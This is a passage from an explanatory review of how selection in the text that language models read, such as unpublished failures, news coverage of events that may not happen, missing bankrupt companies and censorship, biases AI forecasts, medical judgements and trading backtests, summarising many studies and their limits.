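Some measurements from the test questions had appeared as evidence during training, including 53.2% of those for the GWAS Catalog. Removing the affected questions changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so memorisation seems to have had little effect.

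When the researchers trained the single-number version on two collections and tested it on the third, it kept 58 to 86% of the improvement in calibration but essentially none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. The researchers acknowledge that the calibration may have carried over because all three collections had a 50% base rate. By the same reasoning, a model trained on balanced data to correct one selection bias could acquire another, and be far too optimistic in an ordinary drug screen, where only one result in ten is positive.

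### When a model reads a favourable abstract

A model can start with a sensible base rate and still be misled by the papers it is given. Yun and colleagues tested 22 models on 30 abstracts from cancer trials. None of the trials had found a statistically significant effect on a main outcome, but all the abstracts contained spin. Researchers in an earlier study had rewritten each abstract to remove the spin and replaced the treatment names with labels such as "treatment A".

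Both abstracts in one pair give the same result for the main outcome, which shows no clear difference between two breast cancer treatments. The original concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the other, while the rewritten version concludes that it was not more effective.

Each model rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. On average, the models' ratings were 3.38 points higher for the versions with spin, compared with a difference of 0.71 points for human experts in the earlier study. Every model, even those that were good at detecting spin, was more affected than the experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, identified spin correctly 97% of the time when asked.

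Part of this difference is reasonable, because some rewritten abstracts include results that the originals left out, and a careful reader should take these into account. But the experts read the same pairs, so this can't explain why the models were more affected than the experts.

The difference fell from 3.38 to 1.14 points when Yun and colleagues prompted the models to decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment. Giving the models the correct labels instead reduced it only to 1.94. The models seem to have learned much of what they needed to discount spin, but did not apply it unless the prompt mentioned spin.

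The researchers repeated the test on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to write the neutral versions. The average difference was 1.99 points without special prompting, and this test had no human comparison. The spin also carried over when models summarised the cancer abstracts in plain language, since other models rated the treatments more favourably after reading summaries of the versions with spin.

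The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The experiment also changed only the prompt text, so it shows that wording can bias a model's assessment of a single trial, but not that pretraining on thousands of such abstracts gives the model a lasting bias toward judging that treatments work.

### Training on failed experiments

If leaving out failures makes models worse, adding them should help. The best evidence comes from chemistry, where databases drawn from the literature contain few low-yield reactions. *Enhancing chemical synthesis* cites earlier work showing that models trained only on successful reactions may propose unrealistic ways to make a molecule. Its remedy is negative sampling, which gives the model artificial examples of failed reactions. This is useful when nobody has kept the real failures, but some of the supposed failures might work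 in a laboratory.

In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) used records of failed reactions to train a model that predicts the products of chemical reactions. They tuned the model, a transformer like most language models, with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. On a carefully controlled dataset, it reached state-of-the-art performance with as few as 20 successful reactions, supported by at least 40 times as many failures. The researchers found consistent results on a more realistic dataset from large-scale reaction screening.

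At least 800 failures therefore made up for a severe shortage of successes, which shows that a model can learn from failures. The experiment does not show that failures correct excessive optimism, because it measured how well a specialised model predicts reactions, not whether a general model overestimates the chance that an experiment will work. Its data also had the opposite imbalance to the published literature, where failures are scarce.

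Lee proposes a more direct test, again with clinical trials. Models would forecast a trial's outcome after reading about related trials that had succeeded, related trials that had failed, both or neither. Lee expects the forecasts to be worse with only successes than with no examples. In a fifth condition, the models would also learn why each trial had failed. This would test only how a model uses examples in its prompt. To measure how missing null results affect pretraining, researchers would need to pretrain paired models, one with the unpublished results and one without.

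The reasons for failure matter because a null result can mean that the hypothesis was wrong, that the method was flawed, or that nobody can tell which. A model trained on failures that are not sorted by cause might classify an effective drug as ineffective when the trial was too small. Reaction screening has less of this problem because chemists can run many reactions under the same controlled conditions and measure the yield the same way whether it is high or low.

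## News coverage and forecasts of events

Journalists have no routine for recording weeks in which nothing happens. A news site may report that schools in Nevada are closing this week. It will hardly ever report that schools in Washington are staying open, although nearly all schools stay open nearly every week. Journalists also cover events that might happen, such as a strike or a bankruptcy, and many of these never do.

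This selection distorts forecasting in two ways. Researchers who write test questions from news articles mostly get questions about things that happened, so a model can score well by guessing that they did. A model that reads the news before it forecasts can also mistake coverage of a possible event for evidence that it will happen. Retrieved news clearly misleads small models in this way, but the evidence on larger ones is mixed. By 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people.

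### Questions written from later articles

The fairest test of a forecaster is to ask about the future and wait, which can take months or years. Researchers therefore often run backtests, in which a model forecasts past events that took place after its training data ended. To get enough questions, some have a language model write them from news articles of the period. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that this method favours events that occurred. In one of their examples, an article about schools closing in Nevada can become a question with the answer yes, but nobody writes an article about schools staying open in Washington, which would give a question with the answer no.

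Suppose that 50 of 1,000 school districts close in a given week, and that news coverage leads to questions about all 50 but about only 50 of the 950 that stay open. The answer to half of the questions is then yes. On this test, a model that gives every district a 5% chance of closing gets a Brier score of 0.4525, while a model that gives every district a 50% chance gets 0.25. Lower scores are better, so the second model ranks first, even though across all 1,000 districts it would still score 0.25 and the first model would score 0.0475.

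The wording of a forecasting question can reveal its answer, even when a dataset has equal numbers of yes and no answers. One question in a dataset that Paleka and colleagues examined is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask this in advance, so the detail suggests that it happened. The researchers estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are like this, though they call this judgement subjective.

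To measure how much a model could gain from such clues, the researchers trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the earlier questions and tested it on the later ones without giving it any articles, so it could not have learned about the events. It answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, although they had balanced the questions so that always giving the same answer would score 50%. On four-option questions from the same dataset, it scored up to 80%, where guessing would score 25%. When they generated new four-option questions with a newer model and better prompts, its score fell to 55%, still far above chance. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two platforms where people write the questions in advance, it scored only 55% and 59%.

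Some dataset builders add a slightly altered copy of each question that has the opposite answer. Paleka and colleagues consider this a partial fix, since the altered questions are just as oddly specific. Adding copies also can't supply questions that are missing from the dataset. If a company closes in early 2025, the correct forecast of its third-quarter revenue that year is zero, and someone could reasonably have asked for that forecast in 2024. But journalists write little about a company after it closes, so a dataset built from later news will probably leave the question out. If it does, a model that never considers closure won't lose points for that on the test.

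Selection can occur even when people wrote the questions beforehand, if researchers keep only those that already have an answer. By 2024, the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" could have an answer only if the answer was yes. If someone had asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, a backtest in 2025 could include the question only because the answer was no, since she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another could be answered without forecasting for reasons like these.

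When a model is allowed to look up old articles during a backtest, the search engine further skews which ones it sees. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 gave prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic. The search engine probably ranks old pages partly by what became important later. The model therefore sees past news that points towards the outcome, which can make its forecasts look better than they would have been at the time.

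Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved any published score is too high, but their experiment shows that a model could get a high score on questions made from news articles without forecasting anything.

### What news does to the forecasts of small models

Questions that people write in advance tend to have the opposite imbalance, because people like to ask about dramatic possibilities, most of which never happen. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) used 500 such questions from prediction platforms, and the answer to only 15% of them was yes. They mainly studied how fake articles can manipulate a forecast, but they also measured the effect of genuine ones.

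The forecasting system searched 17.4 million English articles from Common Crawl's news collection and used only those crawled in the 60 days before the forecast. A language model rated the articles for relevance, summarised the most relevant ones and made five forecasts, and the system took the median. Both models tested, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-8B, are far smaller than the leading ones.

The Brier score has two parts, which help to explain the results:

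Brier score = (average forecast − share of events that happened)² + variance of the individual errors.

The first part measures whether the forecasts are too high or too low overall. The last column of the table excludes this part and is an estimate from Lu and Zhang's rounded figures.

| Model and news | Average forecast | AUROC | Brier score | Variance of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
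| Qwen, no news | 33% | 0.707 | 0.159 | 0.127 |
| Qwen, up to 10 articles | 49% | 0.722 | 0.250 | 0.134 |
| Qwen, cautious prompt, up to 5 articles | 39% | 0.744 | 0.184 | 0.126 |
| Hermes, no news | 42% | 0.719 | 0.192 | 0.119 |
| Hermes, up to 10 articles | 48% | 0.750 | 0.226 | 0.117 |

The news slightly improved both models' ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, measured by AUROC, but it also raised their forecasts, which were already much too high. Qwen's Brier score worsened by 0.091, and about 0.083 of that came from the higher forecasts. Someone who knew the 15% base rate and always forecast it would have scored 0.127, better than any version of the system, and market prices scored 0.074.

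The cautious prompt described this selection to Qwen, with statements that most questions of this kind resolve no and that coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen. The average forecast fell by 10 points. The prompt may not explain the whole drop, because this version also used fewer and more relevant articles. Lu and Zhang also improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222 without mentioning base rates, by having Qwen make a separate forecast from each article and taking the median.

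They explain this by a tendency of small models to raise their forecasts as the number of articles grows, from an average of 20% with no articles to 46% with three to five. Part of that difference could be real, since likely events may get more coverage. In a control, which gives a cleaner comparison, adding five articles that a language model had written to be balanced raised the average forecast by 3 to 7 points. It is hard, though, to write about a possible bankruptcy without making it sound more likely. A supposedly balanced article about whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent described subpoenas and missing reserves.

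Small models also seem to have trouble weighing a series of reports. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), models that received every news update on a question, in order, did not consistently do better than models that received only the latest. The larger models tested, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were often more likely to revise their forecasts in the wrong direction when they had the full series.

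### Mixed effects on larger models

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four larger models 150 questions from the first half of 2025, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets per question. Overall accuracy, calculated from their published figures, rose from 62.7% to 66.0% for GPT-5 and fell by 2 to 4 points for GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. With only 150 questions, none of these differences means much. The subject of the question seems to have mattered more. Averaged over the four models, news raised accuracy from 47% to 59% on finance and from 52% to 59% on sports, but lowered it from 63% to 49% on entertainment and from 68% to 58% on technology. These figures are also rough, because each subject had only 25 questions.

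Accuracy doesn't account for how confident the models were. Brier scores do, but the study's are harder to trust. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitical questions without news and still scored 0.40. If its probabilities had always favored the answers it gave, its score could not have been worse than 0.34. The scoring may have treated a model's confidence in the answer "no" as a probability of "yes".

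Individual errors show how coverage can mislead a model. One question asked whether American tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model correctly answered no with 85% confidence. After reading headlines from April and May that such a rise was likely, it switched to yes. Another question asked whether applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. The model made a forecast about the Mid-America Trucking Show instead, because most of the snippets were about that event, which has the same initials and appears far more often in search results.

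Newer models benefit more from news. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) counted a question as a failure if the models' average Brier score on it was worse than 0.25. Out of roughly 300 questions, retrieval turned 41 failures into successes and 11 successes into failures. Another 76 were failures with or without retrieval.

One of the corrected questions asked whether the Bank of Korea would keep its interest rate at 2.50% in July. Without news, the models gave this a probability of 60 to 83%, because the bank had left the rate unchanged many times in a row. That base rate was misleading in this case. With current news reports, every model lowered its estimate to 30% or less, and the bank did raise the rate.

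A question about India's uncrewed Gaganyaan G1 mission had the opposite result. With only a news archive to search, no model gave a launch by mid-September more than a 40% chance, and there was no launch. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 also found a possible launch window that people had shared on social media. They gave it more weight than a newer statement by the head of the programme, who expected a launch at the end of 2026 or later.

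### English-language coverage of the war in Ukraine

The errors described so far involve unrelated questions. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) looked for a consistent error on a single subject, Ukraine. It used 111 markets from Polymarket, where people bet money on events and the price serves as a probability. Sixty-five were about whether one side would control a certain place by a certain date, and 46 were about diplomacy.

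Models made forecasts on about eight dates in each market's life, predicting its price up to seven days ahead. In one condition they had only a description of the market and recent prices. In another they also had a price chart, English-language news, a war map and traders' comments. The researchers measured the models' bias relative to the market price a week later, and compared their errors with the error from assuming that the price would not change. The table covers the territorial markets.

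| Model | Bias with prices only | Bias with all English material | Added error, news alone | Added error, all English material |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.8 points | +2.3 points | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.0 points | +3.4 points | 2.4% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | +3.2 points | +4.6 points | 4.0% | 6.5% |

A positive bias means that the model gave Russian gains too high a probability. The English material raised the average bias from 2.0 to 3.4 points, although the change for Gemini 2.5 Flash was not statistically significant. News was only part of that material. Judging by the errors with news alone, news caused about a fifth of the increase in error for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about three fifths for the other two models. The traders' comments may have contributed, since the market also leaned towards Russian gains.

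Polymarket overestimated Russian gains by 3.5 points compared with what happened. Khandoga and colleagues describe the models' 3.4-point overestimate as nearly matching this, but they measured that figure against Polymarket. Since the market was already too high, the models probably overestimated the real outcomes by more than either figure, as the researchers also say.

The researchers argue that the errors come mostly from the text, because a fourth model made similar errors even though its training data included the forecast period and it was much more accurate overall. When the English material led it to raise a forecast of Russian gains, the change was wrong 72% of the time, compared with 64 to 72% for the other three models. Comparing these rates with 50%, as the researchers do, makes them look worse than they are. Only three of the 65 territorial markets ended in yes, so most prices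 had to fall to zero eventually, and even random increases would probably have been wrong more than half the time.

A better reason to suspect the coverage is that the same package of material did not harm forecasts on the diplomatic markets. News outlets report an assault on a town but may not report another week in which the town holds out. The models' written reasoning has a similar imbalance. "Advance into" occurred 77 times near mentions of Russia and never near mentions of Ukraine, and the models considered what would follow "if Russia succeeds" 60 times but never did so for Ukraine. The questions probably explain some of this, if most of them were about places Russia was trying to take.

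Adding Ukrainian military sources lowered the average bias only from 3.4 to 3.2 points and made the diplomatic forecasts of both Gemini models worse. All the added sources were on the Ukrainian side, so they may have offset one bias with another instead of giving the models better information.

### Whether the lean comes from the corpus or from post-training

The forecasts in both studies were too high even before the models received any news. Pretraining on text in which events outnumber non-events might explain this. Another possible explanation is post-training, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant, because the model might learn to be encouraging during that stage.

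Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested 16 models on 60 short scenarios about such things as exams, shops and exercise routines. For each scenario, they asked separately for the probability of the good outcome and of the bad one, which should add up to 100%. Their measure is

Skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad)).

If a model gives a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of failing, the skew is 72 − (100 − 20) = −8 points. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Of the 16 models, 14 were optimistic, with average skews from 4.2 to 16.6 points. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), were pessimistic. In a separate set of questions that stated the base rate, such as a graduate programme's 25% acceptance rate, every model repeated the rate and the skew was zero.

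The labels are questionable, however. The formula is equivalent to P(good) + P(bad) − 100, which stays the same if the good and bad outcomes are swapped. A positive skew therefore means that a model gives too much probability to whichever outcome the question names. In a smaller analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 counts as optimistic with a skew of 6.1, but it gave good outcomes an average probability of 49.8% and bad outcomes 56.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave bad outcomes the higher average.

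A tendency to say yes to whatever a question describes could still help explain why small models answered 33% or 42% on questions where the true share was 15%. This error differs from both expecting things to go well and having learned a wrong base rate. A model that had learned the 36% success rate of ventures in the earlier example from its corpus would answer 36% for success and 64% for failure. Its skew would be zero, even though the true success rate was 10%.

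To find out when the skew arises, Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models, which have only been pretrained, with the chat versions made from them. Six base models had a positive skew and five a negative one, ranging from −33.7 for Llama-3.2-1B to +16.1 for two Qwen3 models. This is evidence against pretraining text giving all models the same lean. Post-training lowered the skew of all five Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised that of all four Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9 points.

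This is good evidence that post-training can change how a model answers such questions, and that its effect depends on the developer. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, because base models are not trained to follow instructions and the two larger Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time. Detecting a consistent but wrong base rate would require a different test that compares base models' estimates with known frequencies.

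In another result, more relevant to news, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised their estimates by 13 to 15 points when the researchers added one favourable sentence to a scenario, and lowered them by 7 to 10 points when they added an unfavourable one. If one sentence has this much influence, a model's estimates depend heavily on which sentences reach it.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

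Despite these errors, AI systems have become very good at forecasting. ForecastBench, the source of Lu and Zhang's questions, also compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

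Metaculus compares people and bots more directly, by having them answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individual people still took the top four places on the combined ranking. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, a bot was in first place on 20 August and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

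Much of this forecasting skill doesn't depend on how often the news mentions an event. Many ForecastBench questions ask whether a number in a public data series, such as a share price or a temperature, will go up. These series have a value for every period, eventful or not, so a system can calculate the base rate directly. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that language models are especially well suited to this. For questions from prediction markets, a system may be able to look up the market price. Paleka and colleagues warn that a system could match the human crowd just by copying it.

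Contest scores are also insensitive to small biases. If a forecaster is 3.4 percentage points too high on every question, the first part of the Brier formula adds only 0.034² ≈ 0.0012 to the score. Qwen's excess of 34 points added about 0.116. A model that scores as well as the best humans therefore can't have a bias as large as Qwen's, but it could have one of the size that Khandoga and colleagues measured. In their study, the squared bias made up only 2 to 9% of the models' total squared error, even though the bias was consistently in one direction.

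Human forecasters are an imperfect standard for judging AI forecasts because they read the news too. The traders on Polymarket had money at stake and still overestimated Russian gains, so an AI system could match good human forecasters and still share their bias.

It is also unclear how far the skill extends beyond the usual contest questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, names conditional forecasts as one open problem, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The selection in news is probably most harmful when a system has neither a market price nor a complete data series to correct it, as is usually the case when forecasting whether a particular small company will close next year.

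## Failed companies missing from financial data

Stock exchanges record failure much better than newspapers do. A listed company has a price every trading day until it leaves the exchange, so researchers can find out what happened to those that disappeared. Many tests of AI traders still cover only companies that survived, which can make the results look too good. There is solid evidence that language models know more about large companies than small ones, but nobody seems to have tested directly whether models favour survivors because failures are missing from their training text.

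### Testing a strategy on past prices

A backtest estimates what a trading strategy would have earned in the past. The tester needs a list of companies, and the easiest one to get is the current membership of a stock index, which leaves out any company that went bankrupt during the test period. Suppose eight out of ten companies gain 10% and the other two lose everything. An investor with equal amounts in all ten loses 12%, but a backtest on the eight survivors shows a gain of 10%.

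In *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, Ranse (2025) estimated the effect for the NIFTY Smallcap 250, an index of smaller Indian companies. The exchange's daily price files for 2016 to 2025 include companies that later left it. Ranse counted 1,437 companies that had been in the index at some point, of which 1,185 were no longer members in September 2025. A portfolio of the 252 current members returned 26.17% a year, compared with 21.23% for all 1,437. Over nine years, 100 rupees would have grown to about 810 in the first portfolio and 566 in the second.

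Most of the missing companies had not failed. Of the 1,437, 16.1% had left the exchange and 33.2% had become too small for the index, but 33.1% had grown too large for it. Leaving out companies that outgrew the index should lower the backtest's return, because many of them had high returns. The gap of 4.94 percentage points is therefore the net effect of errors that partly cancel out.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the exchange doesn't publish past membership lists. Ranse reconstructed them by ranking companies on the value of shares traded on a given day, as a substitute for total market value. One unusually busy or quiet day could move a company into or out of the reconstructed index, which would exaggerate the number of departures. The full portfolio also seems to include companies before they joined the index, so no investor at the time could have known to hold it.

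### What happened to the published results

Early tests of AI traders were narrow. FinMem, a trading system built on a language model, was tested on five stocks over six months, and TradingAgents on three stocks over three months. Such tests often use stocks like Tesla and Amazon, which are famous partly because they had already done well. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a broader test called FINSABER. It covers 2004 to 2024 and uses stocks drawn from the S&P 500's membership at the time, including companies that were later removed from the exchange.

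Li and colleagues first repeated an earlier test. FinMem's developers had reported a 61.8% return on Tesla between October 2022 and April 2023, when holding the stock would have lost 20.5%. On the same stock and dates, Li and colleagues got 19.9% with GPT-4o mini and 5.3% with GPT-4o. Most of the reported gain therefore disappeared before they added any other companies to the test.

The table shows the results of the broader test for two ways of choosing stocks, at random or by strong recent returns (momentum). The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of its returns, so a higher ratio means more return for the same risk.

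| Strategy | Annual return, random stocks | Sharpe ratio, random stocks | Annual return, momentum stocks | Sharpe ratio, momentum stocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |

FinAgent, another AI trader, earned the highest return on the momentum stocks, but its Sharpe ratio was well below that of buy and hold. Both figures are averages over many separate stocks, so a few very large gains may have raised the average return without raising the average ratio much. In the researchers' further analysis, neither system had a statistically significant alpha, which is the return that market movements can't explain.

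These results combine a wider choice of stocks with a longer period, so they don't isolate the effect of leaving out failed companies. An intermediate test, which used the longer period but only Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft, helps separate the two. The AI systems clearly led only on Tesla's annual returns, so much of their published advantage disappeared even though every company in the test had survived.

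However, the choice of stocks greatly affects the level of returns. Buying and holding the four famous stocks returned 22.2% a year on average, compared with 6.7% for the random ones. Some of the famous stocks have shorter price histories, and the gap reflects picking exceptional winners as well as leaving out failures.

Testing an AI trader only on companies that survived raises the returns of buy and hold too, so it need not exaggerate the trader's advantage over the market. The effect depends on what the trader buys. A strategy of buying after bad news should benefit especially, because none of the companies in the test went on to collapse. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) examines 409 share price falls of at least 3% after bad news about 56 large American companies. Buying after every fall beat the average of the 56 stocks by 0.94 percentage points over 20 trading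 days, and no AI agent did better by choosing which falls to buy. The study follows these companies through 2020, 2022 and 2026, so it probably leaves out any whose bad news ended in failure.

### Models that already know the outcome

A backtest set in 2018 can mishandle a company that went bankrupt in 2019 in three ways. If the company is missing from the backtest's list of companies, no strategy can lose money on it. If it is listed but the training text contained little about it, a model may judge it by what it learned about better-known companies. A model trained in 2024 may also avoid the stock because its training text covers the bankruptcy. This last error is look-ahead bias, the use of information that nobody had at the time of the decision.

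Adding bankrupt companies to a backtest can increase the effect of look-ahead bias, because a model can profit if its training data included which companies failed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the outcomes in their test. They argue that this should have helped the AI traders, which still did worse than a buy-and-hold strategy.

Wang measured this kind of memory by giving models only a stock's ticker symbol and the dates of an earnings announcement. GPT-5.6 Luna's predictions of whether the stock would beat the market were correct for 59.2% of announcements before its training data ended, but only 53.3% of later ones. In the trading test, an agent based on Gemini gained 0.33% per announcement before its training cutoff when it knew the company's name, and lost 0.26% per announcement after the cutoff.

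Hiding a company's name may not stop a model from recognising it. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), commercial models given masked news about a company picked it from four similar candidates in 62 to 74% of cases. A guess based only on how much news each candidate had would be right 28% of the time. But recognising a company doesn't mean remembering what its stock did next, and showing one of the models the real names didn't improve its predictions.

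The advantage from memory also seems to vary by task. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026) compared newer models with GPT-2, whose training data predates recent outcomes. The newer models had a negligible advantage in ranking stocks by one- and three-month returns before their cutoffs, and it did not shrink afterwards. The twelve-month results were inconclusive on whether hindsight had helped.

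Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, tried to distinguish memorized outcomes from a general bias about a company. They had models complete a sentence about whether a company's stock went up or down after each of twelve dates. A model whose confidence varies with the date has probably memorized specific price movements. If its confidence stays the same, it probably has what they call a brand prior, such as a tendency to rate Nvidia as a strong company.

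Their method, FinCAD, reduces the influence of these memories while the model writes its answer. It computes the scores for each possible next word twice, once with the financial data and once with a prompt that encourages the model to recall the past, then combines them:

adjusted scores = (1 + α) × scores with data − α × scores from memory.

The strength α is larger for dates that the model appears, based on its confidence, to have memorized. In backtests on five very large companies, the method lowered one model's average return for 2010 to 2020 by 67.1%, the largest change among the five models. Results for 2025 changed little for the three larger models.

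FinCAD is designed to leave brand priors, such as the belief that Nvidia is a strong company, mostly intact on the grounds that they are legitimate reasoning. But in a backtest that starts in 2010, that belief can also be hindsight if the model learned it from articles written after Nvidia succeeded. A method that removes only memories tied to specific dates would leave this kind of survivorship bias in place.

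### Do models favour large or surviving companies?

The best evidence on thin coverage comes from *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*. Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked models 197,011 questions about the yearly revenue of 17,621 American companies between 1980 and 2022, including companies that later went bankrupt. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the true figure. For a company with ten times the market value, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high for GPT-4o and about 3.6 times as high for GPT-4o mini. The models also gave more wrong figures for large companies, because they more often gave no figure for small ones.

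The language models did better on the 430 companies with records for all 43 years than on the full sample, which Shah and colleagues attribute to survivorship. But long-lived companies are probably also larger on average, and size still mattered within this group. Separating the effects of survival and size would require comparing failed and surviving companies of the same size.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that training text that over-represents large, surviving companies can lead models to prefer them. But a model could know more about these companies without preferring them, and the paper includes no experiment on the link between training text and preferences. It cites one study in which models were more confident about larger companies and another that reports a preference for large ones. Kong, Lee and colleagues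 are right that the field neglects survivorship bias. Only two of the 164 papers they reviewed (1.2%) mentioned it, while 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias.

*Your AI, Not Your View* by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six models equally strong invented arguments for buying and selling a stock to test their preferences. Each model chose ten times per stock, and its score was the absolute difference between the number of buy and sell answers, divided by ten. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest, while GPT-4.1 averaged 0.43 and 0.40. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring quarters was statistically significant in four of the six models.

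The score shows that some models answer more consistently about large companies. It can't show that they favour those companies, because a model that always sells them scores 1, just like one that always buys them. A model that chose at random would still average about 0.25. Lee and colleagues suggest that more training text about famous companies gives models stronger opinions of them, but they did not test this. Their sample was 427 companies that had stayed in the S&P 500 for five years, so even the "small" ones were large and none had failed.

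In *Your AI, On a Dial*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) applied a signed version of the score to five models and found that Qwen3-8B and Llama-4-Scout leaned most strongly towards buying. Adjusting a single neuron in each model could shift its answers towards buying or selling across all the stocks. When a model favours a company, its answer may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to say "buy".

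Other studies disagree about whether a company's size affects how models rate it. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) found that seven models strongly favored certain investments, such as Apple and Microsoft stock, even after attempts to remove the bias. In *Are LLMs Rational Investors?* (2024), which tested older models, the correlation between a model's scores and a company's market value was always below 0.1.

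A small experiment by Shah and colleagues comes closest to linking a model's knowledge of companies with its recommendations. GPT-4o recalled the past revenues of 2,751 companies, forecast their revenues for the next year and then answered "buy", "sell" or "do not know". The paper describes the method as the same logistic regression it used earlier, but the published coefficients for the three answers add up to 100% only if they are percentage points. Read this way, the share of "buy" answers rises from about 2% for companies worth $100 million to about 25% for those worth $100 billion, while "do not know" falls from 96% to 76%.

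"Sell" answers were rare for companies of every size, so GPT-4o mostly declined to judge small companies rather than rating them poorly. An investor who followed its advice would still end up holding mainly large ones. The experiment did not compare the advice with later returns, so some of its preference for large companies may have been justified. The experiment also required revenue figures up to 2023, which excluded companies that had already failed.

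### A stricter test that still relies on survivors

Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built a system to prevent look-ahead in the data. An AI agent designs strategies from approved tools that cannot use future prices. The system also records every strategy the agent tries and requires stronger evidence as the number grows, because the best of a hundred worthless strategies will often look good by luck.

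This statistical correction can't replace the restriction on data. When Gencay deliberately gave one strategy the next day's returns, the strategy easily passed the corrected test, with a Sharpe ratio of 34.7.

GPT-4.1 then proposed a hundred strategies using data from 2017 to 2021. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for an equally weighted portfolio of all the stocks. From 2022 to 2025, its ratio fell to 0.18 and it earned 4.7% in total, while the equally weighted portfolio earned 40.8%. None of the AI-discovered strategies, including those from a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, met Gencay's standard.

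The tools can't stop a model from using what it learned in training. Lee and colleagues list June 2024 as GPT-4.1's cutoff, so its training data could include text about more than half of the later test period. This probably helped the agent little, since it was writing general rules about price patterns rather than picking companies by name.

Gencay also acknowledges that the 453 stocks come from a current list and include only eight that left the market during the study. He argues that this makes the active strategies look better, so their failure is more convincing. That is reasonable for strategies that only buy, but a strategy that also bets against stocks loses its best opportunities when bankrupt companies are missing. The equally weighted portfolio of the same stocks also benefits from the list. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 is a fairer comparison because its returns include the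 losses on companies that later left the index. It earned 51.5% over the same four years.

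## Censored text and the political views a model learns

In the earlier cases, text mostly went missing by accident or for commercial reasons, but censors remove text because of its political content. The missing text therefore covers subjects that people may later ask a model about. Most of the research is about China, where the government restricts what people publish and scripts some of it. State media clearly reaches training corpora, and in one experiment, training on it made a model's answers more favourable to the government. The effect of deleted text is much harder to measure, and a model that refuses to discuss a subject may still have learned a lot about it.

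### Deletion and repetition

Censorship keeps some text out of a corpus by deleting it and deterring people from writing more like it. Officially approved text stays online, where anyone can read it for free and other sites copy it.

Suppose journalists write equal numbers of critical and approved articles. If censors remove four out of five critical articles and no approved ones, five approved articles survive for every critical one. If each approved article then appears on ten sites and each surviving critical one on two, the web has 25 approved copies for every critical one. Corpus builders usually remove duplicates, but they can miss copies that differ slightly.

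*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies of Chinese social media which found that censors disproportionately remove posts linked to collective action, while even very negative criticism of the government can stay online. A corpus of the surviving posts would therefore underrepresent protest more than discontent.

### Two encyclopedias in one language

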